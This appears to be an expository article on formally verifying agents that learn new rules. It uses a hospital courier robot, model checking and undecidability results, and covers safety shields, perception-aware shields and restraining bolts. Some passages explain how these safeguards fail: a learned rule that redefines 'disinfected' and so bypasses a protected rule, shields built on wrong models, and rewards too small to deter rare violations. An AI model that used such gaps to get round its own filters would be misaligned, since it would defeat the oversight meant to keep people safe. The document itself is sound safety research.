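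The formal definition of an agent in the 2010 paper includes three finite lists: the external events it can recognise, its own conclusions that count as events, and the actions it can perform. Learning may lengthen the two lists of events but not the list of physical actions, because a new rule cannot give the courier a new physical ability.

The order of events looks like a worse problem. Ten different events that each happen once can arrive in 10! orders, or about 3.6 million. If the agent learns to recognise two more events, there are 132 times as many orders (12!). Costantini and colleagues infer that static methods can verify only quite simple properties.

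But a model checker merges orders that lead to the same state, as it did for P0. One of the 2010 paper's own examples is an agent that opens and closes a door and treats only its latest action as current. However long the sequence, the agent's view of the door ends up as open or closed. Costantini and colleagues also acknowledge that many combinations of events are irrelevant to a given property. The size of the search therefore depends on how much the agent remembers:

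| What the check has to distinguish | 10 kinds of event | 12 kinds of event |
|---|---|---|
| Every order in which each event happens once | 3,628,800 | 479,001,600 |
| The last five events, in order, with repeats | 100,000 | 248,832 |
| Only which events have happened so far | 1,024 | 4,096 |

The premise is strongest for an agent whose rules can consult its whole history, because that history grows as long as the agent runs. But according to the same paper, the store of older events will have a limited size, so the agent must delete some of them. This limit makes the number of possible memories finite, though it may still be far too large to search.

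### Teachers that come and go

Nobody can predict which robots will share the courier's floor next year or what rules they will offer. Costantini calls verification in advance "clearly insufficient" for systems that agents can freely join or leave.

However, the verifier doesn't need to predict the courier's teachers to check a property of the courier alone. The verifier can assume that any rule the courier is able to accept may arrive at any time, much as AJPF allows for any combination of sensor facts. The result then holds whether the teachers are honest, mistaken or malicious. The check depends on how many different rules the courier could accept.

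The agents that teach matter more when the property being checked concerns the whole group, such as "two robots are never in the isolation room together". The check then has to include how many other agents there are and what they do.

### Repeating the check

The papers give a technical reason and a practical one for not repeating the check. The technical reason is that verifiers apply model checking by rewriting the agent's interpreter in another language, which they can't do again each time the agent learns something. This is the weakest step in the argument, because the interpreter stays the same when the agent learns a rule. Verifiers who have translated it once can supply the new rules as data. AJPF runs the agent's own interpreter, so it needs no translation. The technical reason is stronger where people translate each agent program by hand.

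An agent needs another check when it learns a new rule, but not when it registers a new sensor fact, provided the first check let the inputs vary freely. Checking every new fact would be impractical, because an agent that registers one every second can't wait twelve minutes for each, which is how long the cruise control's check took. Rules arrive less often. A courier that accepts two rules a week could spend a whole night checking each of them.

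Recent work on language-model agents also suggests that guarantees can keep up with change. *SEVerA* (Singh, 2026) describes a method for producing self-evolving agents that must meet a formal specification on all inputs. Every call to a language model has a contract for its output. A wrapper rejects outputs that break the contract, and a verified fallback is available if the model produces nothing acceptable.

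*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) uses a statistical test instead. The agent may adopt a change only if the change passes the test, and all the tests share a fixed error budget. On 52 software repair tasks, the mechanisms that supply these tests with evidence raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one language model and from 29 to 34 with another. A statistical certificate is weaker than a proof about every run, but the agent gets a new one with each change.

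### Counting what an agent could learn

If the set of learnable programs is small enough, verifiers can check all of them before deployment. Suppose that every rule the courier learns must have two conditions from this list of six:

- at the depot, in the corridor or in the ward
- late, carrying or disinfected

It must also have one of five actions: moving to the depot, the corridor, the ward or the isolation room, or sending a message. There are 15 pairs of conditions, and 15 × 5 = 75 possible rules. If the courier can add at most two of them to P0, the number of possible programs is

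1 + 75 + (75 × 74)/2 = 2,851

where the 1 is P0 itself. At one second per program, checking them all takes about 48 minutes. Even if each took as long as the cruise control, one computer would finish in 24 days.

The 75 rules include both parts of the short cut. One tells the courier to move to the isolation room if it is late and carrying, and the other tells it to move to the ward under the same conditions, so the check would have found the problem before any robot offered the short cut. Five of the 75 rules can take the courier into the isolation room when the courier isn't disinfected, assuming that its record is accurate and its disinfection never expires while it is inside. Of the 2,851 programs, 365 contain at least one of those five rules, and the other 2,486 meet the hospital's requirement.

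Checking each program from the depot would still miss some cases, because the courier learns in the middle of a run and a new program can start in a state that it would never have reached by itself. If the courier drops the short cut while it is in the isolation room, it goes back to P0 in a place that P0 has no rule for leaving. A better search treats learning and forgetting as steps that can happen at any time. Each state then combines a program with one of the courier's 32 situations, which gives at most 91,232 states. If the courier can also discard any of P0's seven rules, as some forms of plan exchange allow, the maximum rises by a factor of 2⁷ to about 11.7 million. A search of that size is large but feasible for such simple states.

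A richer agent has far more possible programs. With 40 possible conditions, 20 actions and four conditions per rule, there are 91,390 × 20 = 1,827,800 possible rules, and about 1.7 × 10²⁹ possible programs of five rules. A computer that checked a billion programs a second would need more than five trillion years to check them all.

That rules out checking the programs one at a time, but there may be other ways to cover them. There are only 1.8 million possible rules, so a computer that spent one second on each could examine them all in three weeks. Checking each rule is enough if the verifier can first prove that no combination of individually harmless rules breaks the property. The two `cleared` rules show why that proof is necessary. The number of programs therefore measures how hard the problem is for the crudest method, much as the number of paths did for testing.

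### When no checker can exist

Both examples limit the length and number of learned rules. Without such a limit, the set of programs is infinite, and verification faces an obstacle that no amount of computing power can remove.

Suppose a checker could correctly report, for any program, whether that program will ever send the courier into the isolation room. A programmer could then write a program that runs a copy of the checker on the program's own text. This program sends the courier in if the checker reports that it never will, and keeps the courier out if the checker reports that it will. The checker is wrong in both cases, so no such checker can exist.

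*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) uses this construction to introduce Rice's theorem. According to the theorem, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Such a question is called undecidable. Prolog can express any program, including the one that defeats the checker, so the theorem applies to an agent that accepts arbitrary Prolog rules.

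*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies the same theorem to self-modification. It models an agent's changes as a computable function that turns one program into the next. Even if the present program is known to be safe, no algorithm can decide in general whether the next one will be. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a system's safety certificate can remain valid only if its behavior has stopped changing.

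That conclusion is too strong if it is meant to cover every agent that learns. The small courier changes its behaviour with each new rule, but a search can still cover all 2,851 of its programs. Gumbau Mezquita would class the courier as narrow AI, which the paper contrasts with systems that can turn into any program. The theorem concerns a procedure that must work for all such systems. It does not rule out proofs about one particular agent, or about a family of agents with limits on what they can learn.

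Melo and colleagues describe two ways to work within the limits set by undecidability. Designers can start with components that have been proven safe and combine them in ways that preserve safety, which yields unlimited safe programs. They can also guarantee that each computation stops after a fixed number of steps, which makes exhaustive checking possible, at least in principle.

A real computer has finite memory, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it, and a complete check is possible in principle. But a computer with a million bits of memory has up to 2^1,000,000 states, too many to check one by one. Melo and colleagues suggest aiming for closer to 2⁸⁰. Even that would take 38 million years at a billion states a second, so a practical check needs much tighter limits or a method that avoids listing states.

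### How bounds restore an answer

Some infinite systems are decidable because they contain only a limited amount of information at any moment. De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi proved this for the situation calculus, a logic for describing how actions change the world, in *Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2015). They call a theory bounded if the number of facts of each kind never exceeds a fixed limit in any situation the agent can reach.

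Their first example is a warehouse robot. The warehouse has k storage places and a shipping dock, each with room for one item. New items keep arriving, so an endless run can involve infinitely many, but the warehouse never holds more than k + 1 at once. The verifier can treat two situations as the same if they differ only in the identities of the items. For a property that depends only on which places are full, a warehouse with ten storage places and a dock has 2¹¹ = 2,048 different situations, however many items pass through.

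De Giacomo and colleagues turn this idea into a general proof that verification is decidable for bounded theories, though it takes exponential time in the worst case. They argue that bounds are common in practice because facts go out of date and agents forget old facts as they learn new ones. A designer can also impose a bound by blocking any action that would exceed it, just as a phone blocks new photos when its memory is full. This can leave the agent stuck unless it always has some way to delete things. *Verification of Data-aware Business Processes in the Presence of Ontologies* (2016) summarises a related result that extends decidability to the executions an agent can bring about through its own actions.

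These results cover an agent that learns an unlimited series of facts, but they don't directly cover one that learns rules, because the theory has a fixed set of action types with fixed conditions and effects. A designer could work around this by storing learned rules as data for a fixed interpreter and limiting their number, length and vocabulary. The courier's 2,851 programs became part of an ordinary search in this way.

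A different sort of bound helps with open systems, where the number of agents has no limit. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) presents a method based on finding a cutoff, a number of agents beyond which adding more doesn't change whether the property holds. If the cutoff is four, checking systems of up to four agents gives the answer for all larger systems too. Cutoffs don't always exist, and the general problem is undecidable.

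That work assumes that the number of agents stays the same during a run. Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues let agents join and leave in *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2019). This problem is also undecidable, because the number of agents in a given state can serve as a counter, and a system with enough counters can simulate a computer. To work around this, they give each agent two extra states, one for not having joined yet and one for having left. Joining and leaving then become ordinary actions in a system that can have any number of agents, as long as that number is fixed during each run, so existing methods for such systems apply.

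The method always gives an answer if each agent's next state depends only on which actions the others perform, not on who performs them or how many do. Rules such as "one robot in the room at a time" usually require an exchange with one particular agent, so they do not meet this condition. For these, Kouvaros and colleagues have a procedure that may not give an answer, but any answer it gives is correct.

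The approach was tested on two small systems. In one, robots with imprecise sensors had to stop in the right part of a track. The model had 1.49 million reachable states and took 30 seconds to build, and all three properties held. In the other, a traffic light controlled a tunnel with room for one train. The model had 45 states. The checker confirmed that two trains could never be in the tunnel together, but found that the light might not always turn green again. If a train leaves the system while in the tunnel, for example by losing its connection, the light stays red for ever. A test with a fixed set of trains would not have revealed this.

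Imperial College London's *Verifying Unbounded and Open Systems* describes the checker, MCMAS-OP, as experimental. Other researchers have used different restrictions. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) covers only safety properties, in systems with any number of agents of known types. *Finite Abstractions for the Verification of Epistemic Properties in Open Multi-Agent Systems* identifies conditions under which a finite model can replace the infinite one.

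This answers the objection about open systems only if the designers know how newcomers will behave. In the method of Kouvaros and colleagues, every agent that joins follows the same template, although they say a finite number of templates would also work. A robot from an unknown manufacturer has no template, and a robot that learns has one only if the template includes everything it might learn. The courier's 2,851 programs could in principle each serve as a template, but the published experiments used agents with fixed behaviour.

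If no such restriction fits the whole system, part of it may still be decidable. In *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems*, Ferrando and Malvone (2022) use a model checker for the decidable parts of a model and monitors to check the rest while the system runs.

### Which properties survive learning

A property is sure to survive learning if its proof doesn't depend on which rules the agent has. The proof that P0 stays out of the isolation room depends on none of its seven rules leading there, so one more rule can invalidate it. Suppose, however, that the courier's loading mechanism cannot take a second item while it is holding one. The proof that the courier never carries two items then depends on the mechanism, so it holds for P0, P5 and any other program the courier could learn.

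The general method is to find an invariant I that every possible action preserves, whatever made the agent choose it:

I(s0) holds, and for every action a and state s, if I(s) holds then I(result(a, s)) holds

where s0 is the starting state and result(a, s) is the state after the action. Changes from outside must preserve I as well. This is more demanding than the proof for P0, which considered each action only in the situations where a rule called for it. Many useful properties will fail the stricter test, but those that pass need no new proof when the rules change.

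The same reasoning can apply to agents that have no fixed list of rules. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, points out that agents built on large language models devise plans that nobody listed beforehand. They still have a limited set of actions and fixed interfaces and permissions. If an agent has no permission to open a door, verifiers can be sure it won't open that door itself, even if they don't know its plans.

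Other properties survive some changes and not others. Suppose the check covers every choice the interpreter could make, and no behaviour depends on the absence of a rule. Adding rules then gives the agent more possible runs, while deleting them takes runs away or leaves the agent stuck:

| Property of the old program | After adding rules | After deleting rules |
|---|---|---|
| Something bad never happens | May fail | Survives, unless it relied on the agent acting in time |
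| Something good always happens eventually | May fail | May fail |
| Something good can happen | Survives | May fail |

The exception in the table matters for the courier. If the courier enters the isolation room disinfected and then loses its rule for leaving, it will still be there when the disinfection expires. The last row gives a weak guarantee. After learning a rule that sends it back from the corridor to the depot, the courier can still deliver an item, but it might also go back and forth forever. The table doesn't apply to programs with conditions that test for the absence of a conclusion, such as "not abnormal" in the flying rule.

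Some properties of a program's text are also easy to preserve. Rice's theorem is about what programs do, and Gumbau Mezquita notes that properties of their text remain decidable. One such property is that no rule contains the action of moving to the isolation room. If every rule names its actions outright, instead of constructing them while it runs, the courier can check whether a new rule would break this property by reading the rule before adding it.

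## Restricting in advance what the agent can learn or do

If the courier reads every incoming rule and rejects any that contains the move to the isolation room, it can learn from anyone and still meet the hospital's requirement. But it then can't use the short cut even when it would be safe. Designers can restrict the agent less by letting it learn freely and filtering its actions, or by only rewarding it for behaving well. The agent then keeps more useful behaviour, but a filter's guarantee depends on a model of the world, and a reward gives no guarantee.

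### Limiting rules and actions

The language bias that keeps an ILP system's search manageable can also improve safety. Cropper and Dumančić describe systems that use metarules, which are templates for rules. In the template P(A,B) ← Q(A,C), R(C,B), for example, the learner may only replace P, Q and R with the names of permitted relations. If no permitted relation leads to the isolation room, the learner cannot produce the short cut, whatever evidence it receives.

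A limit on the length of rules is weaker than it looks, because some ILP systems invent new relations as they learn. The template above allows only two conditions, but a system called Metagol gets round this by defining a helper relation and using it in a second rule. A courier limited to two conditions per rule could do the same:

```
hurry :- late, carrying.
enter_isolation_room :- hurry, in_corridor.
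```

Entry now depends on three conditions. Any count of the programs an agent could learn has to include the relations it could invent.

Designers can also fix the list of actions in advance, which works if the actions are described at the same level of detail as the requirement. P0's actions are whole moves from room to room, so deleting one keeps the courier out of the isolation room. If the actions were "drive forward one metre" and "turn left", a learned sequence could take the courier into that room even if no rule mentioned the room.

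An action list is also blunt. Foster separates capability from authority: an agent that can send an email doesn't have permission to send one in pursuit of every goal. The courier should be able to enter the isolation room, but only when disinfected. Designers could express this with a protected rule, which learning may not alter:

```
may_enter(isolation_room) :- disinfected.
```

The interpreter would carry out the move only if `may_enter` holds. But protecting the text of the rule isn't enough. If the courier learned `disinfected :- late`, the protected rule would let it in whenever it was late, just as a new rule about penguins changed what the flying rule implied. The courier must therefore reject any learned rule whose left side is `may_enter`, `disinfected` or any other relation that the protected rule depends on, and it must accept the fact `disinfected` only from a sensor or the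 staff. Then nothing the courier learns can affect when the protected rule applies.

### Building a filter

The protected rule is a small filter between the agent's decision and its action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) shows how to construct such filters, called shields, automatically. The agents in the paper use reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from rewards, but a shield uses only observations and actions, so it would work equally well for an agent that received its rules in a message.

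The construction starts from a safety property and a coarse model of the environment. The property takes the form of an automaton, a machine with a limited number of states that reads the trace step by step and enters an error state if the trace breaks the property. The model lists what might follow each action. A program combines the two into a game between the agent and its environment, and solves it backwards:

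1. Mark every state that breaks the property as lost.
2. Mark any other state as lost if the environment can force the agent from there into a lost state, whatever the agent does.
3. Repeat the second step until it adds nothing. The agent can stay safe from all the remaining states.
4. Allow an action only if every result that the model permits is one of those remaining states.

Working backwards matters because the last moment before an accident is often too late to prevent it. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' examples, a tank holds up to 100 litres and must never be full or empty. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield enforces two limits that the specification doesn't state. It refuses to open the valve above 93 litres, because from 94 litres the level could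 reach 100 before the valve may close again. It also keeps an open valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds of outflow from 3 litres could empty the tank.

Designers can place the shield before the agent decides, where it gives the agent a list of safe actions, or after the agent decides, where it replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield prevents every violation as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could lead to a violation after that action.

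If the real environment does something outside the model, the guarantee no longer holds. The construction counts this as a win for the agent, because the agent only has to be safe in the environments the model describes.

In tests on grid worlds, a simulated car, the submarine game Seaquest and the water tank, generating a shield took at most two seconds wherever the paper gives a time. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. Shielded agents did at least as well on their tasks as unshielded ones and usually learned faster. These environments had simple rules that the researchers knew. A hospital floor would need more modelling, and the resulting model would be harder to trust.

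### The courier's filter

Suppose the hospital puts a shield on the courier. In the model used to check P0, the disinfection could expire at any moment, even as soon as the courier enters the isolation room, so every state inside the room is lost. The shield therefore blocks all entries, which is no better than deleting the action.

To allow the short cut, the designers need a more informative model. Suppose each disinfection lasts a fixed time, the courier tracks the minutes left, and it takes one minute to enter the room and at most three to get out. The courier breaks the requirement if it is inside with no time left. Being inside with two minutes left is also unsafe if it hasn't begun to leave, because leaving might take three. The shield therefore allows the courier to enter from the corridor only with at least four minutes left.

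This holds whatever the courier has learned. A late courier can take the short cut if it has twenty minutes left. When it has two minutes left, the shield removes that option, and the courier follows P0's own rule and takes the ordinary route to the ward.

Besides blocking entry, the shield has to be able to replace "do nothing" with "leave" when three minutes remain. Otherwise, a courier that had learned only the first half of the short cut would stay inside until its time ran out. If a trolley could block the door indefinitely, no number of minutes would be enough, and an accurate model would require the complete ban again.

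### When the disinfection sensor is wrong

The shield gets information about disinfection only from a sensor or a record. Suppose the courier's disinfection has expired before one late trip in ten, and the sensor wrongly reports "disinfected" in 5% of those cases. If the courier always tries to take the short cut when late, the shield would reduce violations from one late trip in ten to one in 200, which is a large improvement but still fails a requirement that allows no violations.

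One response is to treat the sensor's output as a set of possible states. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical method to turn a neural network's single guess into a set that includes the true state with a chosen probability. The shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the set. If the courier's set included both "disinfected" and "not disinfected", the shield would keep the courier out.

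Scarbro and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot that stood in for an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. Requiring more certainty made the sets larger, which reduced the chance of leaving the taxiway but raised the chance that no action was safe in every state of the set, leaving the robot stuck. The robot completed more runs at 95% certainty than with a shield that took the camera's reading as correct, but fewer at 99% and above because it got stuck so often. The 95% figure assumes that the robot meets the same mix of situations as in the calibration data, and a shield changes that mix by changing where the robot goes. They leave a full safety guarantee for the shielded robot to future work.

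Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, instead keep track of how likely each state is, and allow for uncertainty about the sensor's error rates. In their worked example, an action is safe in only one of two states. Before the sensor reading, the probability of the safe state is between 40% and 60%. The sensor gives this reading 70–90% of the time in the safe state and 20–40% of the time in the other one. Taking the least favourable value of each, the probability of the safe state after the reading is

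0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 54%

The most favourable values give 87%. A shield that requires at least 60% blocks the action, because it goes by the worst case.

The ranges come from tests of the sensor, and a strict standard requires many tests. With the confidence intervals that Scarbro and Mangal use, a disinfection sensor that made no mistakes in 100 tests could still be wrong up to 3.6% of the time (at 95% confidence). To lower that limit to 0.1%, the hospital would need about 3,700 tests without a mistake. Even then, the result would apply only while the sensor stayed as accurate as it was when tested.

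In the experiments, the version of the shield backed by a proof was practical only for smaller models. A version that needs less computation handled larger models but doesn't have the same guarantee.

A small risk at each step can also add up. Scarbro and colleagues prove that if perception is perfect, the agent never gets stuck, and the shield limits the risk of each action to λ, then the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most

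1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

Over 30 steps, this limit is 26% with λ = 1% and 96% with λ = 10%, and a limit of 96% rules out very little. Anyone who reads that a shield keeps risk below 1% needs to know whether the figure applies to one action or a whole shift.

### What a filter costs

A shield blocks some actions that would have turned out well, because its model allows for the worst case. The courier with three minutes left, for example, could nearly always have crossed the room in time. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that a shield blocks actions only when necessary, but they define necessity relative to the model, so their proof doesn't rule out such blocks. A shield with a coarser model blocks more actions.

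Some goals may become unreachable. Suppose an item is for a patient in the isolation room and the courier has two minutes left. The courier can't deliver the item until somebody disinfects it, and it has no rule for asking. The shield will also let it go back and forth between the depot and the corridor for the rest of the day, since this breaks no safety property. The designers would have to add a fallback, such as calling a member of staff when the shield blocks the same delivery twice. The problem is worse if a learned plan has replaced P0's rule for the ordinary route, as some forms of plan exchange allow, because the courier would then have no alternative when the shield blocked the short cut.

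A shield also can't enforce a property that depends on something it doesn't observe. The courier's shield receives the courier's location and the minutes left. These inputs don't show whether another robot is already in the isolation room, so the shield can't enforce a rule against two robots being there together. Even if each robot had its own shield, both shields could allow entry at the same moment. Requirements such as "don't alarm the patients" are harder still to enforce, because someone would first have to turn them into facts that a sensor can report.

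### Filters that change as the agent learns

Designers often lack a good model of the environment when they deploy an agent. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, a 2026 paper on environments in which each action leads to the next state with certain probabilities, surveys shields that build a model from what the agent observes. Combining the paper's own method with these shields can give provable safety, but only if the model's accuracy is formally guaranteed.

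A learned model is least accurate early in learning. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that shields based on a single best estimate of each probability can allow unsafe behavior. Its method instead uses a range for each probability to keep the agent safe with high confidence during and after learning. As more data narrows the ranges, the shield blocks fewer actions. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also updates the shield along with the model, and studies how often to do so.

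According to *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025), a shielded agent may break its specification if the model is wrong about which states can follow which. If a model of the hospital left out the door between the corridor and the isolation room, the shield could fail however accurate the model's probabilities were. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the model from a simulated grid world, so users don't have to write one. That removes a source of human error, but the shield then depends on the accuracy of the simulation.

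*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) applies ILP to the shield itself. The specifications include assumptions about the environment as well as safety and liveness properties. When the environment violates an assumption, the system learns a repaired specification and weakens the agent's goals only if it has to. In Seaquest and a simulated mine pump, agents with this shield earned close to the best possible reward and complied fully with the logical specification.

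This reduces the risk that a fixed shield makes a goal unreachable, but it brings back the original problem, because a check of the first shield doesn't cover the repaired one. A hospital could let the system weaken a delivery goal by itself but not change the isolation-room requirement. It could also let the courier tighten its own filter at any time but require staff approval to loosen it.

### Rewards for following a specification

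If designers can't model the environment well enough to build a shield, they can try to train the agent to follow the specification. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) describes a method named after the device that restricts droids in *Star Wars*. The restraining bolt observes the world through its own sensors and gives a reinforcement learner extra reward when a trace satisfies a temporal formula.

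The agent and the bolt work with separate sets of features. In one example, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party. It knows its own position and where the items and people are, but it can't recognise anyone or remember who has had what. The bolt has access to each guest's identity, age and previous servings. Its formula requires the robot to serve every guest exactly one drink and one snack, and to serve no alcohol to minors.

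A program translates the formula into an automaton, which reads the bolt's features after every action. The robot receives the automaton's current state as an extra input, which indicates how far the task has progressed, and a reward when the automaton reaches an accepting state. The robot never receives the guests' ages. Nobody has to specify how the two sets of features relate, because the robot learns from the rewards that follow its actions.

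With two guests and four items to serve, the simulated robot learned to satisfy the formula after about a minute. In the game Breakout, an agent that could fire at the bricks and another that could only bounce a ball both learned, under the same bolt, to clear the columns from left to right. These results show that the method can work but not how often it fails, because the researchers chose time limits long enough that the agent always found a policy that satisfied the formula.

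The guests also sat in known places, so the robot could presumably learn which seat must not get alcohol without learning anything about age. If the guests swapped seats after training, it might serve alcohol to a child.

The courier has a harder version of this problem. Suppose the bolt has access to the disinfection status and the courier doesn't. The automaton for "never in the isolation room while not disinfected" needs only two states, one for traces that have kept the rule so far and one for traces that have broken it. Its state therefore gives the courier no information about disinfection until the rule has been broken. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that a learner doesn't need the bolt's features, but one step of the proof assumes that their current values don't help predict their next ones. That assumption doesn't fit disinfection, since a courier that is disinfected now will probably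 still be disinfected in a minute.

The courier can then only decide whether to use the short cut in general. Say that arriving on time is worth 1, that the bolt pays 5 for a trip without a violation, and that the disinfection has expired on one late trip in ten:

| Route when late | Reward for punctuality | Expected reward from the bolt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Short cut | 1 | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 | 5.5 |

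A courier that learns perfectly will take the short cut and break the requirement on a tenth of its late trips. But with a reward of 20 from the bolt, the ordinary route is worth 20 and the short cut only 19. If the disinfection expires before only one late trip in a hundred, the short cut is worth 20.8 and is again the better choice. The rarer the violation, the larger the reward needed to prevent it.

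De Giacomo and colleagues say they don't guarantee that the agent will satisfy the formula during or after training. Proving that a trained agent satisfies it would require a model of how the agent's actions affect the bolt's features, and the method was meant to avoid building one.

A bolt also affects only what an agent learns from rewards. If the second robot sends the short cut as a rule, the courier can run it at once, before learning from rewards not to.

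### Bolts inferred from an expert

*Imitation Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues, 2020) addresses cases where nobody can write the formula but an expert can do the task. The bolt's automaton is inferred from traces that the expert has labelled as good or bad. The expert and the learner can have different sensors and actions, because the traces record only what the bolt observes. In the paper's version of Breakout, for example, the expert fired at the bricks and the learner bounced a ball.

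The learning algorithm normally queries a teacher who knows the right automaton. No such teacher exists here, so a program answers the queries. When the query is whether a trace is good, the program returns "no" if the expert labelled that trace as bad, and "yes" otherwise. The algorithm stops when its automaton accepts all the good traces and rejects all the bad ones.

The method worked in all three of their games, although the learned automaton usually differs from the true one, according to the WhiteMech research group's page on the experiments, *Transfer Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts*. Each game had only one good trace. The conference poster attributes the success to traces that were "complete enough". The researchers could confirm this because they had written the correct formula and could test the trained agent against it. A hospital that needed to infer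 its bolt would have no correct formula to test against.

Treating unlabelled traces as good makes the automaton permissive. Suppose each step of a trace records one of five things: the depot, the corridor, the ward, the isolation room while disinfected, or the isolation room while not disinfected. There are then 5⁴ = 625 four-step traces. If the expert has labelled 20 of them as bad, the program will return "yes" for the other 605, including unrecorded trips that break the hospital's requirement. The bolt may then reward the courier for such a trip. The second robot, which ignores disinfection, would even label the trip as good.

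The opposite default, treating every unlabelled trace as bad, would withhold the reward from harmless variations. A better approach is to infer the delivery task from the expert and write the isolation-room requirement by hand as a separate filter.

### Defining a faithful copy

An inferred bolt does not define what it means to copy another agent correctly. *Mimicking Behaviors in Separated Domains* (De Giacomo, Fried and colleagues, 2022) requires designers to define this in a temporal logic formula. The formula, called a mapping, relates the traces of agent A, which acts in one domain, and agent B, which acts in another. B moves after each of A's moves, without knowing what A will do next. An algorithm searches for a strategy with which B satisfies the mapping whatever A does.

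| Mapping | Form | Who decides when to stop | Computation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-wise | G (φ → ψ): whenever φ holds for A, ψ holds for B | A | Polynomial time |
| Target | F φ → F ψ: if A ever reaches φ, B reaches ψ at some point | B | Exponential in the number of targets |
| General | Any temporal formula over finite traces | Either | Doubly exponential in the size of the formula |

If A is the second robot and B is the courier, a target mapping could be "if the second robot delivers its item, the courier eventually delivers its own". Under this mapping, the courier would count as a faithful copy even if it always took the ordinary route. A point-wise mapping such as "whenever the second robot is in the isolation room, so is the courier" would force it to copy the short cut. The same demonstration can therefore teach the courier safe or dangerous behaviour, depending on which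 mapping the designers write.

Unlike a restraining bolt, this method either produces a strategy that provably satisfies the mapping or proves that none exists. But it requires a complete model of both domains, and the courier must be able to observe the second robot's state throughout.

The model also assumes that each agent fully controls its own domain, so the courier's disinfection can't expire on its own. Designers could treat the expiry as one of A's moves and add the mapping "whenever the disinfection has expired, the courier is not in the isolation room", but this would miss some violations because B always gets to answer A's move before the mapping applies. The algorithm would accept a strategy in which the courier waits in the room until its disinfection expires and then leaves, even though a real courier would break the requirement by still being in the room at the moment of expiry.

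## Checking again after each learned change

Restrictions set in advance will sometimes keep out a rule the courier needs. The courier can instead take in the rule, then check the changed program before acting on it. Gordon (2000), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, worked out how to do this fast enough for an agent already at work. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of robotics, which forbids a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. That law is too general to check, so Gordon uses narrower properties, such as never deleting a user's file.

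The method is a cycle:

1. Designers write the agent's plan or evolve it in simulation.
2. A model checker verifies the plan, and the designers repair any faults.
3. The agent starts work.
4. When circumstances change, the agent changes its plan.
5. The checker verifies the new plan. If the plan fails, the agent repairs it or tries a different change.

Steps 4 and 5 repeat as long as the agent runs. Gordon focuses on making the second check fast and leaves repair methods to later work.

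### Plans that depend on what other agents do

Gordon's example is a mission to another planet. A far rover collects samples and hands them to a relay rover, which takes them to a lander. Each plan is a finite automaton, a set of states with transitions between them:

| Agent | States | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Far rover | collecting, delivering | collect, deliver |
| Relay rover | receiving, delivering | receive, deliver |
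| Lander | transmitting, pausing, receiving | transmit, pause, receive |

At each time step, every agent chooses an action that its current state allows. It then observes what the others did, and the combination of actions determines its next state. For example, if the lander transmits while the relay rover receives, the lander moves to its receiving state, ready for a delivery.

The mission has two requirements. The relay rover must never deliver while the lander is transmitting:

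N (relay_delivers ∧ lander_transmits)

And whenever the far rover delivers, the lander must eventually receive something:

G (far_delivers → F lander_receives)

Gordon calls the first an invariance property, a kind of safety property that forbids certain actions or combinations of actions at all times. The second is a response property, a kind of liveness property in which a trigger must eventually lead to a response.

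Both requirements involve more than one agent, so the checker combined the three plans into a product automaton. Each of its states combines one state from each plan, so it has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 states. The checker confirmed that the plans meet both requirements. Gordon remarks that most readers probably couldn't confirm this by looking at the plans, even though the plans are small.

As with the four couriers, the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents. Three agents with 45 states each have 91,125 joint states.

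Gordon chose automata over rules because, although rules can express a plan more briefly, their complex interactions "make them very hard to verify". A single new rule may add transitions from many states. Deleting a rule can also add a transition, if the interpreter tries rules in order and the deleted one was blocking another. To apply Gordon's results to a logic-based agent, designers therefore have to translate its rules into an automaton, as in the search of the courier's states, and compare the automaton's transitions before and after learning.

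### Changes that need no second check

Some changes are safe in advance: if a property held before the change, it is certain to hold afterwards. Gordon proved which changes have this guarantee when there is a single plan, either for one agent or for a whole team:

| Change to the plan | Invariance | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a transition, or allow it for fewer actions | Preserved | Preserved |
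| Add a transition | May fail | May fail |
| Allow an existing transition for more actions | May fail | May fail |
| Redirect an action to a state that the agent could already go to from there | Preserved | May fail |
| Redirect an action so that the agent stays where it is | Preserved | May fail |
| Redirect an action along a new transition to another state | May fail | May fail |

The proof for deletion is short. Let L(S) be the set of infinite action sequences that plan S allows, and let S′ be the plan after the deletion. Any sequence that S′ allows uses only transitions that S also had, so

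L(S′) ⊆ L(S)

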